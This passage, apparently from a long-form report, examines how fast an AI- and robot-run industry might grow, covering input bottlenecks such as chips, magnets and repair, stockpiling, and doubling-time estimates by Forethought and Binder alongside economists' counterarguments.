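A plant's share of a car's value differs from its share of the labour that goes into the car. The money that a car maker pays its suppliers goes to workers, owners and governments further up the chain. Suppose 60% of it ends up as wages. For every $100 that the finished car costs, the plant's own workers then earn $7 and the suppliers' workers about $47, so automating the plant removes 13% of the total wages. If the suppliers' workers earn half as much per hour, because many of them live in poorer countries, automating the plant removes only 7% of the total hours. That is close to the 5% in the invented example near the start, where robots took over only final assembly.

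Share of value is an even worse guide to whether production can continue. In *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), the IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would raise the cost of a car by just 0.1%, which means they make up only about 0.05% of the cost. Yet when China restricted them in 2025, some car plants had to stop. A plant that made everything in a car except the rare earths, or 99.95% of it by value, would have had the same problem.

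Over a few years, buyers can find substitutes for a missing input if its price rises enough, as economists would normally expect. Japan, for example, cut its total rare earth demand by 30% after China's 2010 export controls. But a factory can't switch magnets immediately when its motor housings have slots for one particular magnet, because a redesigned motor needs new tooling and tests before production.

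### Which inputs would be hardest to supply without people?

The table ranks the inputs from hardest to easiest. The order is a judgement. It assumes that AI systems can do most of the desk work, so the remaining difficulty comes from physical work and from the number of other industries each input depends on.

| Input | Where people would be hardest to replace | Would a stockpile help? |
|---|---|---|
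| Advanced chips | Building and servicing the machines that make them | Yes, because chips are small and last for years |
| Machine tools and moulds | Final fitting, measuring and correction | Partly, because machines last but need spare parts |
| Repair and installation | Faults and sites that differ every time | Only with spare parts, not with the work |
| Buildings and power stations | Most of the work on site | Only if the industry stops growing |
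| Magnets | Mining, and tuning a new plant | Yes |
| Screws, bearings and gearboxes | Setting up machines for new parts | Yes |
| Battery cells and sensors | Maintenance and quality problems | Partly, because cells lose capacity with age |
| Training data | Recording skills for the first time | Yes, because copies cost almost nothing |

Chips rank first because their supply chain includes most of the others. An EUV machine contains precise bearings, magnets, sensors and many chips, and it needs a specialised building with constant power and maintenance. Magnets rank lower than their news coverage might suggest, because making them takes far fewer steps than making chips. China's control of the supply is a political problem for American companies, but the export controls would barely affect a robot industry inside China.

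Repair may well deserve to rank higher. It ranks below machine tools here because robots able to assemble any machine could probably replace whole modules, even if they couldn't repair them. Replacing modules wastes parts, but it is more predictable than repairing them.

### Could a stockpile take the place of a chip plant?

Chips and precision machinery will probably be the last inputs the factories can make for themselves, because they come from a very long chain of specialised companies, and a robot industry would have to copy each company's machines and know-how. Even Tesla, which is richer than almost any other robot maker, relies on ASML for lithography and Intel for advice in its plan for Terafab. A smaller industry would still need most of the chain, because one EUV machine requires much the same range of suppliers as a hundred.

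But a humanoid plant may not need to close this gap for a long time, because it could stockpile its "vitamin parts". If BotQ ran at its full capacity of 12,000 robots a year, and each robot used 4.5 kilograms of magnets, it would need 54 tonnes of magnets a year, which would fit in a cube less than two metres wide. If each robot's processor and memory weighed a kilogram, a year's supply would weigh 12 tonnes, less than a lorryload.

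Stockpiles are cheap, too. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed magnet rare earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million, half the price of one EUV machine.

An industry could also settle for less advanced chips. Motor controllers and battery electronics mostly use older designs, which plants can make without EUV lithography machines. The AI processor is harder to make, but several robots could share one if a company ran their AI on a computer in the building. The robots would stop if the connection to that computer failed, but protecting a cable is easier than building a lithography machine.

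A stockpile of parts that would last ten years at the present output would last less than three and a half if output doubled every year, because the plant would use one year's worth in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. To keep doubling, the industry would have to buy ever larger amounts or learn to make the parts itself.

The stockpile must also include spares for the machines that make the robots' parts. If a plant has ten years' supply of processors but no spare controller for its only magnet press, it will run out of magnets when the controller fails. Each supplier that the industry has taken over needs its own store of spares, and it is hard to know in advance which spares it will need. Car makers had used rare earths for years before they found out, in 2025, how quickly they needed new supplies.

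Stockpiled chips would give an industry without people several years to learn how to make its own. But it could not stockpile technicians' labour, so robots would have to do the ordinary maintenance in every plant and mine from the first day.

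## Estimates of how fast a self-reproducing robot industry could grow

An economy that grows by 2% a year, roughly the American rate, takes 35 years to double. Two recent estimates suggest that an industry run entirely by AI and robots could double in about one year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published the first in May 2025. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, published the second, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, in August 2026. Both assume that AI can already do all human work, including controlling robots, but Binder uses a more detailed method.

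The two estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of their methods, Binder thanks Davidson for comments, and both estimates rely on US government figures for the value of factories and machines.

### Three stages

Forethought expects industrial growth to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and get advice as they work. Forethought estimates that this could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

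That may be too generous. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the third part of Binder's technical series, cites findings that management, research, computers and workers' education explain only about a third of the differences in how much plants produce from the same inputs. The rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement errors, which better advice wouldn't change.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers and make more of themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small things can copy themselves faster. In the note's examples, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Nobody has machines like that. The estimate of about a year applies to the start of the second stage.

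### How quickly factories could make factories

One of Forethought's methods compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturing would need about two years to produce as much as it already had.

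Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would slow growth a little. The calculation also ignores labour, which is very roughly half the cost of making new capital. Robots would cost something too, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for it. They also suggest that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

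The last adjustment changes the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. The calculation also leaves out wear. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, replacing it costs about $0.4 trillion and leaves $2.2 trillion for growth. But new factories would start producing before the two years were up, which shortens the doubling time. With both corrections, the unadjusted doubling time is about 1.7 years.

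A more serious problem is that the $5.4 trillion excludes the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturing needs. A self-reproducing industrial base would have to copy those as well.

### How quickly a robot could pay for itself

Forethought's other method starts with a single humanoid. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that good AI control would make it twice as productive per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in about five months.

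But the $100,000 covers only a small share of the cost of the plant that made the robot, because a company normally spreads that cost over many years, perhaps ten. To double the number of robots in one year, the industry needs a second set of plants within that year, and the new robots have to bear the full cost of those plants. If, for illustration, $20,000 of the $100,000 pays for plants, the robots would take about 13 months to earn the cost of doubling their number. If plants account for $40,000, they would take about 17 months.

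Building factories quickly costs more. New factories usually take one or two years to build, and Forethought says a five-month doubling time would mean building them in weeks. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, so Forethought raises its estimate from five months to one or two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less, because AI could take over the design and management work that might make up half of a robot's cost.

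Present robots could do far less than $240,000 worth of work a year. At 40% of a person's efficiency, the middle of UBTECH's range for its Walker S2, a robot working three shifts would do $48,000 worth of work a year. It would take just over two years to do $100,000 worth, excluding the cost of new plants and assuming it could do every job.

Even with perfect robots, the method works only for the first few doublings. Each robot replaces about six workers, so a hundred million robots would do the work of 600 million people and push wages down sharply. A robot's work would then be worth much less than $240,000. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the one based on factories.

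They also call the whole paper a rough research note, and its conclusions vary slightly. In the main text, they expect a first doubling time of around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

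Growth could speed up later because costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience. The note estimates that robots would become half as expensive, and so multiply twice as fast, after every one to five doublings. If the first doubling took a year and costs halved every three doublings, ten doublings would take about 4.4 years instead of ten. This assumes that everything else the robots need, such as power stations, gets cheaper at the same pace. According to the note, one slow input could hold back the rest.

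### Binder's method in a two-industry economy

Binder's method includes the mines and power stations. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and other government tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder combines both sets of tables with von Neumann's method for finding the fastest an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes into expansion.

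Suppose an economy has only two industries. One makes machines, including robots and buildings, and the other makes materials, including electricity.

- To make $1 of machines a year, a plant needs $1 of machines and uses up $0.50 of materials.
- To make $1 of materials a year, a plant needs $2 of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the machine industry has $100 billion of machines, it can make another $100 billion of machines a year. To do so, it needs $50 billion of materials, and the materials industry needs $100 billion of machines to supply them. The whole economy then has $200 billion of machines. Of the $100 billion of machines it makes in a year, $20 billion replaces worn-out machines and $80 billion is left for growth. The stock of machines grows by 40%, to $280 billion. If each industry gets half of the new machines, the stock grows by 40% again the next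 year, and it doubles in just over two years.

With hundreds of industries, a computer has to find the right balance. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses 398 industries, does this by solving

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of what each industry makes in a year. Ax is the part that industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment the economy needs to grow at rate g. In the example, the line for machines is 100 = 0 + 20 + 0.4 × 200.

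The equation has no workers because Binder replaces them with robots and computers and adds their cost. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, and that every 130 workers require $425,000 of data centre. By his technical figures, a tenfold increase in these costs would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at present operating hours, though he says in his essay that even an increase of this size would not make a significant difference.

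The table shows how Binder's estimate of the doubling time changes as he adds more costs. The right-hand column is for plants that run around the clock, except for normal maintenance stops.

| What the calculation includes | Present operating hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
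| Delays in building and installing | 18 months | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 months | 26 months |

An automated economy could grow much faster than the present one because it could reinvest far more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be free to work in them.

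Making robots would be a small part of this economy. At the fastest growth rate, it accounts for 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. A shortage of excavators or machine tools could hold a country back even if it had all the humanoid plants it wanted.

Binder also thinks that production could speed up without new inventions. Today's factories use expensive machines to save labour, but if robot labour were cheap, simpler equipment would often be better. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less machinery per ton of steel than a modern one. Factories could also do without offices and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to four to eight months. He is more confident about removing the offices than about the other changes.

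### The first doubling takes longer

The present economy has the wrong mix of industries for such rapid growth. In the two-industry example, suppose the machine industry starts with only $40 billion of the $200 billion of machines, and the rest are in materials plants that mostly serve consumers. The economy can make only $40 billion of machines in the first year, and half of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 10% instead of 40%. Even if all the new machines go where they are most useful, the stock takes about three and a half years to double. Each later doubling takes just over two years.

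The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this reasoning to 71 American industries. It holds consumption at its present level so that people don't get poorer while the economy changes. Binder uses electricity and other utilities as a guide to the size of the whole economy, because everything needs energy and building power stations takes a lot of capital. In the model, with realistic building delays, utilities double in about four years and again in roughly two more.

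The robot population in the model passes 20 million around the fourth year. If the country started with 100,000 humanoids, which is probably about as many as the whole world has, the number would have to double about every six months to reach that. Many of the robots would be arms or driverless machines, which are easier to make, but this is still a very fast start.

Binder compares his result with a 2025 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly became very strong. Epoch also found that production of more established kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months. Counterpoint expected shipments of just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. From there, shipments would reach about 1.4 million in 2030 if they doubled every 10 months, but only 400,000 if they doubled every 16 months. To reach even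 the low end of Epoch's range, they would have to double about every seven months.

Epoch has also built an economic model of AI called GATE, which links spending on chips and research to automation and growth. In GATE's default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*. The figure astonished the economists who discuss it there.

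### AI that can do every job

None of these calculations estimates whether or when AI will be able to do all human work. As Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI smart enough to do the work people do at a competitive cost. He thinks current systems are not close to it, and says his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

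Binder argues that robotics won't be an obstacle once AI can do every office job. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, but these machines lacked a cheap mind to control them. Because office jobs include engineering and animation, an AI that could do them all would already understand space and movement well enough to operate a robot.

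This argument is persuasive for many jobs, but Tesla's broken hands and Figure's failing forearms are hardware problems. A company could test the argument fairly directly by having skilled people assemble a whole humanoid by remote control, using only robots, and reporting how long it took and what broke. If they succeeded at a reasonable speed, better AI would probably be enough, but if they failed, the robots would need better hardware too.

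### If one task in 20 still needs people

Binder argues that the few tasks AI and robots might be unable to do would limit growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could switch to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers, and by that time AI would probably have learned the last task as well.

The arithmetic is right if every worker can switch and is willing to. Suppose 5% of workers already do the remaining task and only a tenth of the others join them. The task then has 14.5% of the workforce, so production can grow 2.9-fold, or about one and a half doublings. If half of the others join, it can grow 10.5-fold. If nobody joins, production can grow only if the people already doing the task become more productive.

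Workers would also have to be trained quickly. If production doubles every year, an occupation with 100,000 people needs 200,000 after one year and 1.6 million after four. That may be possible for simple work, but technicians who repair chip-making machines need years of training. Binder's reply also assumes that people can work where they are needed. In Lee's example, a mine in Chile still needs a few workers, and it may not find them even if millions of people elsewhere are looking for jobs.

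Binder's 20-fold growth also depends on human cooperation. If the remaining workers refused to help or died, production would stop as soon as the economy ran out of the things those workers had made or repaired.

### Why some economists expect much slower growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study "weak links", tasks that hold back the rest of the economy. They use a number, σ, to describe how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. At their baseline of 0.3, if machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or only about 3.6.

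This differs from Binder's 20 mainly because Jones and Tonetti leave out the effect of freed workers moving to other tasks. If all of them moved to the remaining 5% of tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by another factor of 20, to about 72 times its original level. The same model gives Binder's figure when every worker moves and σ is zero, meaning that the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

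Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Their model therefore allows for very fast growth once machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti disagree with Binder mainly about how long that will take.

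The forecasts rest on an estimate that machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, people would still be doing half of their present tasks in 35 years. The underlying figures came from asking ChatGPT to research which tasks companies had automated. The paper calls this measurement "heroic" and warns that its numbers may change.

Jones's case for caution also rests on the history of computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats his point that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. The people using that power are not 100 million times more productive, and American growth stayed near 2%. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast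 majority of weak links.

The computer example is good evidence against expecting much from partial automation. It is weaker evidence about an economy in which computers can also control robots, because past gains in computing did not make it possible to manufacture workers.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for spreading new ideas evenly over all tasks. Companies would have a strong incentive to work on whatever was holding them back, as Figure did when it redesigned its robot's wrist. But some bottlenecks may remain even with a large research budget, and the critique doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be if research were targeted this way.

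In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of this gap to different estimates of when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. The post puts this around 2030, whereas Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. The humanoids of 2026 still mostly move boxes and parts, so 2030 would require very rapid progress. Bayesian Investor also thinks hardware is now a bigger obstacle than software, the opposite of Binder's view.

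Many of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades would not slow down a robot industry, because factories don't need kindergarten teachers, professional athletes or carers for dementia patients. But their list also includes rewiring a renovated building, and an industry that doubled every year would need an enormous amount of wiring.

Some critics accept that AI will be very powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and faster scientific progress, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude below those of people who expect explosive growth.

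### Imports

An input-output table can make a country look more self-sufficient than it is. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the United States as a closed economy that makes all its own inputs. When an American company buys a Dutch lithography machine, the model in effect assumes that American machinery makers could have built it with their usual equipment, and it leaves out the years they would need to learn how.

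Binder repeats the calculation for 18 countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable, doubling times with free labour range from 1.0 to 1.8 years. The American result is therefore not a quirk of one country's statistics. But all of these countries import machines and materials from each other and from China, so the comparison doesn't show that any of them could grow alone. This objection would be much weaker for a worldwide robot economy.

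The broad categories can also hide a bottleneck. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that the most advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that expanding production could compensate for long delivery times. He also admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a larger industry might be hiding the problem. New chip plants also need know-how, which money alone wouldn't supply.

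### Construction time

A factory contributes nothing until it is finished. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with a single industry. If its capital could grow at rate r with no delay, and each new plant takes L years to become useful, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 0.79 a year, the economy doubles in about 10.5 months if there is no delay, 14 months if the delay is half a year, and 22 months if it is two years. Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, doubling r shortens the doubling time only from 22 months to about 15.

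Binder's main estimate uses average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before the factory opens. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a building that takes a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, Binder's economy would still double in about 18 months.

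His estimate for individual industries also includes the time a new chip or chemical plant needs before it runs properly. But the fastest version leaves out all time spent on permits or waiting in a supplier's queue. Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that is already growing steadily, because suppliers grow with it, but less so for the first few years, when everybody would want the same machine tools at once.

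### Ore and oil

Mining gets harder as companies use up the best deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that building up five times the present economy would push the grade down to 0.25% and double the equipment needed for each ton of copper. Iron and aluminium are much more plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables and motors. Since mining is a small part of the economy, he finds that more difficult mineral mining would slow growth only slightly.

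Oil is a bigger obstacle. Expanding the economy fourfold with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 1.9 years at 2023 costs and 1.5 years at projected 2030 costs. With nuclear power, it would take about 1.4 years at either set of costs. These figures don't account for construction delays or consumption.

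One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further. This supports an estimate of two or three years for the doubling time, which is still much shorter than the present economy's 35 years.

### Would anyone allow it, or want it?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build them in another. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industry. In an interview summarised in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he also argues that competition makes restraint unstable. If two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years at the growth rates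 in his model.

The argument is weaker while supply chains run through several countries. A government that welcomes the robots still needs chip-making machines from the Netherlands and magnets from China, so a few other governments could hold it back by refusing to export them. China's licence rules for rare earths show that governments are willing to restrict exports. An economy that had reached full closure would be much harder to stop.

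Demand can also limit growth, as it did for FANUC. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Other readers replied that governments could want more factories for an arms race, or owners could want them for their own projects, so growth wouldn't need ordinary consumers.

Ordinary demand would also support a lot of growth. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. And a robot that could replace workers would sell far better than FANUC's arms. If it cost $30,000 and its work was worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks of running nonstop.

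Saving is probably a more realistic limit on growth than demand, because people might prefer to consume more of the output now. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, utilities take 2.4 years to double if the economy reinvests as much as it can and plants run around the clock. They take 3.8 years if the economy saves only about as much as the United States does today, and just under six if people consume 80% of output. Building delays would add about a year or more. Growth would still be much faster than today, but the economy's first doubling would take several years rather than one.
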